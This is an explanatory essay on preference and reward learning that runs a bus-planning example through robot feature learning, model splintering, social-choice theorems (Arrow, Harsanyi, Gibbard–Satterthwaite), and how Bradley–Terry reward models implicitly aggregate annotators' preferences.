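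Two further tests produced errors. In one, which used a different starting position, some movements away from the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the people making them cared about the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it down at once, so a single demonstration could fit poorly even though the feature was in the library. Combining all 12 demonstrations identified the right feature.

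When someone pushes the robot as it moves, a quicker estimate is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1, and u* has size 3. Then a push of size 3.1 gives a β of about 5.7, and a push of size 5 gives about 0.2. The extra effort in the second push suggests that the person wanted to change something other than the known features.

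When a push has a low β, the robot learns less from it. In a study with another 12 people, this significantly improved the robot's behaviour when the library lacked the feature they were correcting, and made no significant difference when the library had it. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing or understanding the task. We should expect this, since ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could also stop and ask. A bus planner should do the same, because if it only ignored Ella's answers, the diesels would stay outside her window.

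### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot responds to the same warning, confidence falling below a threshold, by asking the person to teach it the missing feature with *feature traces*. To give one, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

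The method assumes that the feature declines steadily along each trace, apart from occasional mistakes. Every pair of points on a trace therefore provides a comparison, so a trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns from these comparisons to give any position a value between 0 and 1. The robot adds the new feature to its library with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update that weight.

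Demonstrations of the whole task have to teach the robot both what matters and how much. They also rarely show bad positions, which traces deliberately pass through. In three tasks, the method recovered the true reward more accurately than a network trained on demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were not significantly worse than those taught by experts. Rewards built on these features beat the demonstration method, even though it had used expert demonstrations on the real robot.

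The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify what is missing from a library. Chance correlations between positions and orientations made learning difficult when the robot's input included both, so the researchers used only one or the other. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for anyone to demonstrate. Noise is easier, since Ella could rank recordings from different distances, from unbearable to inaudible.

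### Language models that propose features

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lesson with a language model's guess. The model receives a person's demonstration and the robot's best attempt, and outputs one feature that could explain the difference. It then writes code to measure that feature, and the robot learns new weights. These steps repeat until the robot's behaviour is close enough to the demonstration.

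On a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), the method scored 0.90 when the missing feature was distance from a laptop and the robot had a new destination. Asking the language model to list all the relevant features in advance scored 0.53, partly because it listed many irrelevant ones. When the missing feature was distance from a person, the method scored 0.66, no better than letting the language model choose both the features and the weights (0.67). The experiments also used the true features to decide when to stop, and a real robot wouldn't have those.

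Recent work also removes and broadens features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronic devices, and removes features that no longer seem relevant. The table gives average scores in a simple navigation game, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The first row is Peng and colleagues' 2024 method.

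| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only add features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Start with a long list and remove features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Ask for a whole new list at once | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Add, generalise and remove | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In tests with five corrections in a row, the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated, while the combined method still did well. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated it significantly better at understanding their intentions. But the researchers chose which preferences participants taught, and most people would share them, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The method relies on the language model's common sense, which fails for unusual preferences. The model might predict that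 Ella dislikes noise at night, but not that her neighbour likes hearing the last bus because it makes the street feel safer. The experiments used GPT-4o, and current models probably predict preferences better, but they would still need information from the neighbour.

Other recent methods make better use of what the robot already records. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify the parts of the robot's input that an instruction makes irrelevant, so the learned reward relies less on coincidences. *QuickLAP* (2025) works out which known features a spoken correction refers to. A feature that seems missing may already be in the library but badly taught. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot look for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations and ask the person about them, because the variation could mean either that the person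 doesn't care about the feature or that they weren't paying attention to it.

### Why a good library stops working

Suppose every small bus in the city used to be electric and quiet, and every large one was a loud diesel. A feature called "small bus" was then as good as a measurement of noise. The city now buys large electric buses. For any number a between 0 and 1, the score

a × small + (1 − a) × quiet

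gives 1 to every small bus in the old fleet and 0 to every large one. But it gives the new buses 1 − a, and choices between the old buses provide no information about a.

Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. An objective that was clear in a simple description of the world has several reasonable versions in a more detailed one. The extra detail doesn't always matter. If the city never bought large quiet buses, all the versions would still agree.

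Armstrong recommends checking each new description against the situations in which the system first learned its objective. Suppose the developer applied "small bus" to the new fleet and only later added noise to the library. The score would seem to have always been about size, and the developer might not notice that people had never chosen between a small bus and a quiet one.

A library can also fail because the system changes its model of the world. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described an *ontological crisis*, in which a system adopts a new model that leaves its old goal no longer well defined. For example, a planner that measures the distance to the nearest bus stop might switch to minibuses that pick people up on request and have no stops. De Blanc discussed translating the goal by matching states in the new model to similar ones in the old. The planner might then treat the minibuses as a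 stop outside every door and give them the highest score for access, even though people without phones couldn't book one.

John Wentworth's *pointers problem* is that people value things as they understand them, and those things may not correspond to anything in the system's model. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of two worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in one world but isn't noticeable in the pictures, so the person ranks the two about equally, despite strongly preferring the world without the genocide. Similarly, Ella might have accepted plan N if the developer had shown her only a map and a list of fares. Comparing plans with equal vectors reveals a missing feature only if people can see how the plans differ.

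Sometimes the person's own model is wrong. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state but has mixed up the switch that leads there with one that leads to an unsafe state. They prove that there may be no reward function that both seems correct to the supervisor and gets the robot to the safe state. Adding features wouldn't fix this. The developer needs to find out what result the supervisor expects.

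People also come to care about things that didn't exist when the developer wrote the list. Nobody would have listed "a driver on board" when every bus had one, but some passengers may care a lot about it once the city tries driverless buses. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. On this view, passengers already had preferences about drivers, but a developer would probably learn more about those preferences from a short trial than from a survey beforehand.

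### What each new feature costs

Every new feature needs a weight, and finding it takes more questions. By Shi and Knox's formula, with the same settings as before, going from three features to four takes about 40% more questions. The developer also has to measure the new feature on old plans before old choices can help set its weight.

The new feature may also be spurious. Suppose a language model proposes 50 irrelevant features, each equally likely to favour either plan in any comparison. If Ella has made five choices between different pairs of plans, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of these features agrees with all five. Each feature that does has only a 1 in 32 chance of also agreeing with five new choices, so the developer should test proposed features on choices that were not used to suggest them.

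A longer list of features can also make it harder to notice that another is missing. The extra features make it easier to find weights that fit a person's answers, even when the real reason for those answers isn't on the list.

Whoever adds a feature changes what the planner aims for. If the bus company defines noise as a 24-hour average, for example, quiet afternoons can offset loud nights. The people affected should therefore approve the measure as well as the feature's name, and the developer should record who proposed it.

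### When to extend the list, restrict the system or ask

A developer can follow these steps when answers don't fit or the situation changes:

1. *Check whether the doubt affects the decision.* Rank the available plans under every version of the score that reasonably fits the answers so far, including versions with the suspected feature. If the same plan wins every time, use it.
2. *Extend the library if the feature passes three tests.* It should improve predictions of new answers, people should agree that the measure captures what they meant, and whoever is responsible for the objective should approve it.
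3. *Until then, restrict the planner to familiar plans.* These are plans whose effects people have already experienced or judged in detail.
4. *Hand the decision back if no familiar plan will do.* People should also decide if they disagree about whether the feature should count, or if a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse.

Suppose the developer adds "quiet at night" to the library, and Q scores 8 on it and N scores 2. If the new feature has weight w and the other weights stay the same, Q's total score is 6.0 + 8w and N's is 6.6 + 2w. Q is ahead if w is more than 0.1. Since the decision depends on w, the developer can ask Ella how much speed she would give up for quieter nights.

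The planner can't judge from the feature library alone whether a plan is familiar. N's vector of (6, 5, 8) is close to Q's, but no diesel buses ran past Ella's bedroom at night before N. The planner has to check the full plan, including its routes, vehicles and hours. Allowing only familiar plans will sometimes exclude a better one, so the city might allow a short trial of a new service if the service is easy to cancel.

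These steps also depend on someone noticing a problem. The developer should regularly show residents full descriptions of the plans the planner has chosen, and collect complaints once the buses are running. If the decision goes back to the city council, the councillors should see the two scores and also how N and Q differ at night.

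## Combining different people's rankings into one measure

Each resident now has a separate score, but the city council has to choose one plan for everyone. Suppose it consults Ana, Ben and Chi. Ben's weights for speed, low cost and step-free access are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. These weights approximate his preferences, which no additive score fits exactly. Chi's weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chi | Sum |
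|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (8, 6, 2) | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| Q (5, 4, 8) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 16.9 |
| R (3, 9, 5) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 17.6 |

Ana and Ben prefer P to Q, Ana and Chi prefer Q to R, and Ben and Chi prefer R to P. Whichever plan the council picks, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

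The *Borda count* doesn't pick a winner either. It gives a plan three points for each first place, two for each second place and one for each third place. Each plan comes first, second and third once, so all three get six points.

### How the choice of scale picks the winner

Adding the scores, which contain more information than the rankings, gives R the highest total. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, adding up people's utilities is the same as adding up their weights. The three residents' weights add up to 0.9 for speed, 1.1 for low cost and 1.0 for access. The combined score therefore weights the features almost equally, although none of the residents does.

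The council could instead rescale each resident's scores so that their worst plan gets 0 and their best gets 1.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chi | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.371 | 0 | 1.371 |
| Q | 0.444 | 0 | 1 | 1.444 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.412 | 1.412 |

Now Q wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Ana's original scores span 1.8 points, while Ben's span 3.5 and Chi's span 3.4. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range nearly doubles Ana's influence relative to the others, so choosing a scale also means choosing how much each person counts. If the council keeps the original scores but multiplies Ana's by some number, R wins when that number is below 1.875, Q wins when it is between 1.875 and 2.1, and P wins when it is above 2.1.

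Both scales require an assumption about how to compare people. With the original scale, the assumption is that going from 0 to 10 on every feature is worth the same to everyone, and with the rescaled one, it is that the gap between the best and worst available plans is. Rescaling therefore gives a resident who hardly cares which plan is chosen as much say as one whose job depends on the bus.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a slower version of R, with a speed of 0. Everyone likes it less than R, and it becomes Ana's worst plan, which raises R from 0 to 0.5 on her scale and Q from 0.444 to 0.722. R's total is now 1.912 and Q's is 1.722, so adding the slower version makes R win.

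### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's rankings or utilities into one ranking or score. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule based only on rankings has a serious flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

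- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every possible set of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Ordering:* the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity:* if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- *No dictator:* there is nobody whose strict preferences the combined ranking always shares.
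- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the combined order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Majority voting fails the ordering condition, as the example of the three residents shows. The Borda count fails independence. If Ana moves Q above P, Q's total rises to 7 while R's stays at 6, so Q overtakes R even though nobody has changed their mind about Q and R. Always following Ana's ranking makes her a dictator, and always listing the plans alphabetically violates unanimity.

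Describing the plans by features doesn't avoid the problem. With non-negative weights on the features, a resident can have any of the 13 possible rankings of P, Q and R, including those with ties. Three residents can therefore have any of the 2,197 possible combinations of rankings.

Weakening the ordering condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the council requires consistency only for strict preferences, not for ties, the remaining rules give every member of some group a veto.

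Restricting the possible rankings is more promising. Suppose the only question is how much to spend, and each resident likes an amount less the further it is above or below their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. If Ben wants to spend £1 million, Ana £2 million and Chi £3 million, £2 million wins. This works for one feature, but the bus plans have three, and the cycle arises because residents trade them off differently.

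### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by starting with utilities. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out the conditions:

1. Each person ranks lotteries over the options by their expected utility.
2. The combined ranking also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined ranking.

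It follows that

U = a1·U1 + a2·U2 + ... + an·Un + a constant

where U1 is the first person's utility and a1 is the weight on that person. These conditions alone allow negative weights. If the combined ranking also rates a lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, the weights can't be negative. If it strictly prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, they are all positive.

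The council can check whether its own preferences meet the third condition. Plan M, with vector (6.5, 5, 5), is halfway between P and Q. Choosing M for certain and tossing a coin between P and Q both give Ana an expected score of 5.9, Ben 5.15 and Chi 5.3. If the residents rank lotteries by these scores, all three are indifferent, so the condition requires the council to be indifferent too. If the council prefers M because the coin toss could leave Chi with 3.6, no weighted sum of the three utilities can represent its preferences.

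### Why the two theorems don't contradict each other

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, while Harsanyi's covers one fixed set of utilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) extends Harsanyi's theorem to rules that must handle every possible set of utilities for lotteries, and adds a version of Arrow's independence condition. The result is still a weighted sum, and the weights on people stay the same whatever their utilities are, which shows that this difference in scope isn't the crucial one between the two theorems.

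The crucial difference is whether the rule can compare one person's utilities with another's. Mongin also proves that there must again be a dictator if the combined ranking has to stay the same whenever someone multiplies their own utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them. The sum doesn't meet that requirement. Multiplying Ana's scores by five leaves her choices among lotteries unchanged but raises P's total to 41.4, ahead of Q's 38.5 and R's 36.0. Amartya Sen had already shown that to avoid an impossibility result, a rule has to compare the strengths of preferences between people, not just know how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

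Harsanyi's conditions implicitly require comparing different people's utilities. John Broome traces this requirement to the assumption that the council can rank any two options, including pairs where Ana gains and Ben loses. Mongin thinks several of the conditions contribute to it. Either way, someone who doubts that utilities can be compared has a reason to reject Harsanyi's conditions.

### Why Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights

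Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not what they should be. Giving Ana's scores a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling them and giving them a weight of 1, and the original and doubled scores describe her choices equally well. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* summarises the criticism that under expected utility theory the weights can't be separated from people's utilities. "Everyone counts equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's scores.

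A council could require that swapping two people's utilities never changes the result. Mongin explains that this requirement produces equal weights. But it assumes that 5 points for Ana is the same amount as 5 points for Ben, which is what needed to be justified.

Even after the council chooses the scales, the weights on people may not be unique. They are unique only if, for each person, there are two lotteries that differ in value for that person and nobody else. With additive scores on three features, no group of more than three people can meet this condition. In a city of 100,000, many sets of weights on people would produce the same three feature weights, so nobody could tell from the combined score how much each resident had counted.

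There is also a dispute about what these utilities measure. Two residents might benefit equally from a faster bus, but one may be more cautious about gambles and so have a differently shaped utility function. Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown only that the combined utility is a sum of numbers describing choices among lotteries, which might not measure well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" probably had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to propose one. This answers the charge that he was measuring something other than well-being, but the council still has to decide whether a resident's caution about gambles should affect how much their bus service counts.

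### Comparing one person's gain with another's

People often compare how much others would gain from something. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) gives the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This person is comparing *differences* in utility, meaning how much each friend would gain, and adding up people's utilities requires the same kind of comparison. A rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparing *levels* of utility, meaning how well off each person is.

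To compare different people's utilities, Harsanyi suggests estimating how someone with another person's tastes, upbringing and experience would feel in that person's position. He admits that we know little about the psychological laws and are likely to misjudge people whose backgrounds differ greatly from our own. But he argues that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential critic of such comparisons, and Arrow thought that adding utilities made no sense.

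Harsanyi's view is more convincing for large differences. The council can be fairly confident that losing the only accessible bus would hurt a wheelchair user more than a two-minute delay would hurt Ana. It has much less basis for deciding whether to multiply Ana's scores by 1.8 or 2.2, and that choice changes the winner.

Adding up people's scores determines how much influence each person has, even if nobody discusses it. Measuring gains by how much people would pay gives richer people more influence. Adding up weights fitted with a Bradley–Terry model gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because consistent choices produce larger weights, just as strong preferences would. A careful annotator could then count for more than a hurried one with the same values.

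### The sum, the product and the worst-off person

Two common alternatives to the sum are the *product* of people's utilities, called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, and the *worst-off rule*, which picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. On the original scores, all three rules choose R. They disagree about three new plans:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chi | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
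|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J (10, 10, 0) | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | **20.0** | 216 | 3.0 |
| K (7, 9, 3) | 6.6 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 19.2 | **238** | 4.4 |
| L (5, 5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 125 | **5.0** |

J has the highest sum; it serves Ana and Ben well but has no step-free access. K has the highest product, because an extra point raises the product more when it goes to someone with a low score. L is the best option under the worst-off rule. Compared with K, L scores 1.6 points lower for Ana and 3.2 lower for Ben, but 0.6 higher for Chi.

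Each rule relies on a different comparison between people. Doubling all of Chi's scores would make K win under both the sum and the worst-off rule, but wouldn't change the product's ranking. Adding 3 to all of Chi's scores wouldn't change the sum's ranking, but would make J win under the product. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero. The council could use the current bus service as zero and measure each person's gain relative to it, but the ranking would then depend on how people rate that service, and the rule would need changing for plans that make someone worse off.

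One compromise is to maximise the sum while guaranteeing everyone a minimum score. A minimum of 4 rules out J and selects K, and a minimum of 5 selects L. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their setting such a guarantee is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Without a guarantee, the council would choose K if it multiplied Chi's scores by a little over 1.57, and L if it multiplied them by more than 8. Because L requires such a large weight, a minimum of 5 seems very demanding.

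Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these guarantees on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Some annotators did worse under the plain sum than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A minimum welfare level prevented this but lowered the average, and the decrease came from protecting a small number of people.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the product and the worst-off rule must each break one of his conditions. If the council applies them to final results, both rank M above the coin toss between P and Q, even though all three residents are indifferent between M and the coin toss. The lowest score is 5.15 for M and 4.05 on average for the coin toss, and the products are 161 and 152.

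*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about what an advanced AI should aim for, concludes that we should trust Harsanyi's conditions over the intuition that equality deserves its own term. Peter Diamond's 1967 objection challenges those conditions. Suppose the city can afford one new accessible stop, on either Ana's street or Chi's, and the two results are equally good overall. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the stop to Ana, but expected utility theory requires the council to rate the two choices equally. The case for summing people's utilities is strongest when a planner makes many small decisions, so that most people's gains and losses roughly balance, and weaker when one decision could leave someone without transport.

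### When people see the features differently

Residents may not all care about the same features. Suppose the developer adds "quiet at night" to the library, and Ella gives it a weight of 0.25 on top of her existing weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If everyone's weights have to add up to 1, hers become 0.32, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.2. Her influence over speed, cost and access falls by a fifth because the library now includes something else she cares about. Ben doesn't mind noise, so he keeps all of his influence over those three features. If weights don't have to add up to 1, Ella has more total influence than Ben.

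Someone may also care about a feature for another person's sake. If Ana values step-free access because Chi needs it, adding their scores counts Chi's need twice. A wheelchair user with less sympathetic neighbours would get less weight for the same need. The developer can ask people to score plans based only on their own use, but that discards their concern for others, which many people consider part of their values.

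When people rate a feature themselves, the same number can mean different things. A wheelchair user might give a steep ramp 4 points for access when Ana would give it 8. Overall ratings have the same problem. One rule ranks plans by their middle rating and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for ratings. With the three residents' scores as ratings, P wins with a middle rating of 5.8. If Ben rates every plan one point lower, Q wins, even though his ranking hasn't changed. If people's standards can vary widely, ratings contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies. Shared descriptions help, such as "8 means that a wheelchair user can board without assistance", but people may still value an 8 differently.

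People can also agree for conflicting reasons. Ana prefers P to Q mainly because it is faster, and Ben mainly because it is cheaper. If the city makes P faster but more expensive, changing it to (10, 2, 2), Ana likes it even more but Ben now prefers Q, which no one could have predicted from the recorded majority for P alone.

Agreement is even less reliable when it depends on conflicting predictions. Suppose Ana would gain 10 points if a trial of driverless buses succeeded and lose 12 if it failed, while Ben would lose 12 if it succeeded and gain 10 if it failed. Ana is 90% sure it will succeed, and Ben is 90% sure it will fail. Each expects to gain 7.8 points, so both support the trial, but their combined score will fall by 2 whatever happens. Greaves describes an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their tastes but not over facts. Harsanyi's theorem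 avoids such cases by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. A feature-based planner can do something similar by asking residents only how they value the possible results and taking the probabilities from a separate forecast.

Finally, the council has to decide whose scores to include. Ella's original weights give P, Q and R scores of 5.2, 6.0 and 5.0. Adding her scores to those of the other three residents raises the totals to 21.0, 22.9 and 22.6, so Q overtakes R. Leaving someone out gives them a weight of zero, which often happens to visitors, children and people who might move to the city later, because they rarely answer surveys. Similarly, Wojtowicz and colleagues note that language model developers who pool annotators' answers without recording who gave them are already setting people's weights through their choice of annotators.

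### Why people may misreport their preferences

A resident who knows how the council combines answers may gain by lying. Suppose the council uses the Borda count and breaks ties in favour of the cheapest plan. The three-way tie then goes to R, Ana's least favourite. If she claims to prefer Q to P, Q gets 7 points, R gets 6 and P gets 5, so she gets her second choice instead of her last. When critics raised this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have answered that his method was meant for honest people.

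Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem affects a wide range of rules. If a rule accepts every possible set of rankings, picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, then either it always follows the same person's ranking or there is some situation in which someone does better by misreporting theirs.

Asking for scores doesn't stop people from misreporting their preferences to get a plan they like better. If the scores are simply added, Ana could multiply her weights by five to make P win. Requiring weights to add up to 1 would prevent that, but she could still claim to care only about speed, which would give P a total of 17.4 against 16.5 for Q and 16.0 for R. Ben can change the result even if each person's scores are rescaled from 0 to 1. By reporting weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, he raises P from 0.371 to 0.611 on his scale,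 and P beats Q, the plan he likes least.

These lies work because the other residents answer honestly and the liar can predict their answers. If all three claim to care only about their most important feature, P gets 16 points and Q and R tie on 17, so Ana gains nothing by exaggerating. A single annotator among thousands would rarely know enough to benefit from lying. A bus company that could organise hundreds of responses is a more realistic threat.

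In a *random dictatorship*, the council draws one resident's name at random and follows that person's ranking, so nobody benefits from misstating their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that holding a separate vote on each choice also removes the incentive to lie in their setting, where people's gains from different choices add up. Exaggerating doesn't help in these votes because only the side a person takes counts.

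Ignoring strength of preference can greatly harm a minority. Suppose 99 residents would each gain 0.1 points from closing a bus stop and one would lose 50. A random dictatorship closes it 99% of the time, although closing it lowers the total by about 40 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do compared with the best possible total. In their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the loss was limited because no weakly interested majority opposed a strongly affected minority. That conflict is likely to be common in planning bus routes, since removing a stop usually saves many passengers a little time and hurts a few people a lot.

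## How reward models trained on comparisons settle disagreement

Developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons are combining different people's preferences, as a council does when it adds up residents' scores. This is less obvious than in the council's case because the aggregation rule is implicit in the fitting procedure.

### The Borda count inside the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose ten people compare every pair of three answers to a question. Six rank the answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the reward a Bradley–Terry model gives it if each answer can have any score.

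| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although six of the ten people prefer A to both other answers. The rewards follow the average win rates, which put the answers in the same order as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that this always happens when every answer has a free score and the best-fitting rewards are finite. If each pair is compared equally often, the proof has three steps:

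1. At the best fit, a small change in the reward of any answer y makes no difference to the likelihood. This means that the sum over all other answers z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (the share of people who prefer y to z) is zero. Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function.
2. The model's average predicted win rate for y therefore equals the actual one. For A, it predicts 42% against B and 78% against C, which average 60%.
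3. If we count an answer compared with itself as a tie, the predicted average is the same rising function of the reward for every answer. An answer with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

Only the averages have to match. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. B is nobody's last choice, while four people put A last. Critics object that the Borda count can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model, because they regard the size of the majority as noise. This changes the aggregation rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and A comes first with two wins.

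Further training can magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), where k measures how hard the developer optimises. If the three answers start out equally likely, B's probability is 51% and A's is 38% when k = 1. When k = 10, B's probability is 95%.

### Why paraphrases can change the winner

An average win rate depends on which rivals are in the data. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of A, and people split evenly when comparing any two of the four versions. Each version of A then wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A gets the higher reward even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because the paraphrases make C, which B always beats, a smaller share of B's comparisons.

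This problem is likely to be common, since language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are not. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the data. An answer's weight is the probability that it is the closest answer in the data to a random point in the space of possible answers. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

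If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the four versions of A share A's third. Including ties between an option and itself, each version of A has a weighted average of 57% and B has 63%, so B wins again. Procaccia and colleagues also add a small penalty for large rewards. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes any reward, as long as people's preferences change gradually across the space.

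The guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Don't take these tablets with alcohol" could be close together by some measures, but people's preferences change sharply from one to the other.

### When everyone prefers one answer and the other scores higher

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't set each answer's score independently. The simplest alternative is a weighted sum of fixed features, which can produce far fewer rankings. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces the other four rankings, just as no weights could put the compromise bus plan M above both P and Q.

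Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this setting *linear social choice*. Each person ranks the answers using their own weights, and the developer must find one set of weights for everybody. Ge and colleagues test whether the result respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks Y above Z whenever everyone prefers Y to Z. The Bradley–Terry model does this when each answer's score can be set freely. Anyone who prefers Z to some third answer also prefers Y to it, so Y must have the higher average win rate.

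This guarantee no longer holds when the score is a weighted sum of features. The theorem covers training methods that choose the weights by minimising a total penalty over all the comparisons, where each comparison's penalty depends on how far the rejected answer's score exceeds the chosen one's. Suppose the penalty can fall below its value at a tie, and the penalty function is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. Then for some features and some group of people, the fitted score reverses a unanimous preference. The Bradley–Terry model's penalty meets these conditions.

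In a small example, five readers compare every pair of four answers, each scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety. Four readers always choose the more helpful answer, and the fifth always chooses the safer one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 | 1.65 |
| X | 8 | 7 | 1.15 |
| Y | 2.1 | 9 | −0.06 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | −0.03 |

Y is more helpful and safer than Z, so all five readers prefer Y. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights, 0.1884 for helpfulness and −0.0505 for safety, give Z a slightly higher score.

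The negative weight on safety comes mainly from the comparison between W and X. Four of the five readers chose W, which is one point more helpful. To predict that split from helpfulness alone, the model would need a helpfulness weight of about 1.39. It would then predict that almost all readers prefer X to Z, which are six points apart on helpfulness, but the readers split four to one there too. A smaller weight on helpfulness and a negative weight on safety fit the disputed comparisons better, because W scores six points lower than X on safety. The comparison between Y and Z pushes the safety weight up, but it has less influence because those answers are only one point apart on safety.

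This result depends on the readers disagreeing. If the fifth reader had agreed with the other four, larger weights would always have fitted better, as they did for Ana's consistent answers. Only weights that got every comparison right could then have brought the penalty close to zero. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the limit that disagreement places on the weights to a budget. Within that limit, comparisons have more influence on the weights if they point in a common direction or involve large differences in features.

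The developer could fix this example by banning negative weights, since nobody wants less safety. That is harder with learned features, which may not have an obviously good direction. The developer could instead estimate each reader's weights separately and add them up. If Y scores higher than Z under everyone's weights, it also scores higher under their sum. This method requires enough answers from each reader and a record of who gave each answer.

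### Whether a more flexible model or better data helps

A reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference when a more flexible formula replaces the weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. Their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers for a polynomial of degree d, so four answers are enough for a weighted sum (d = 1) and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters' size is suitably limited.

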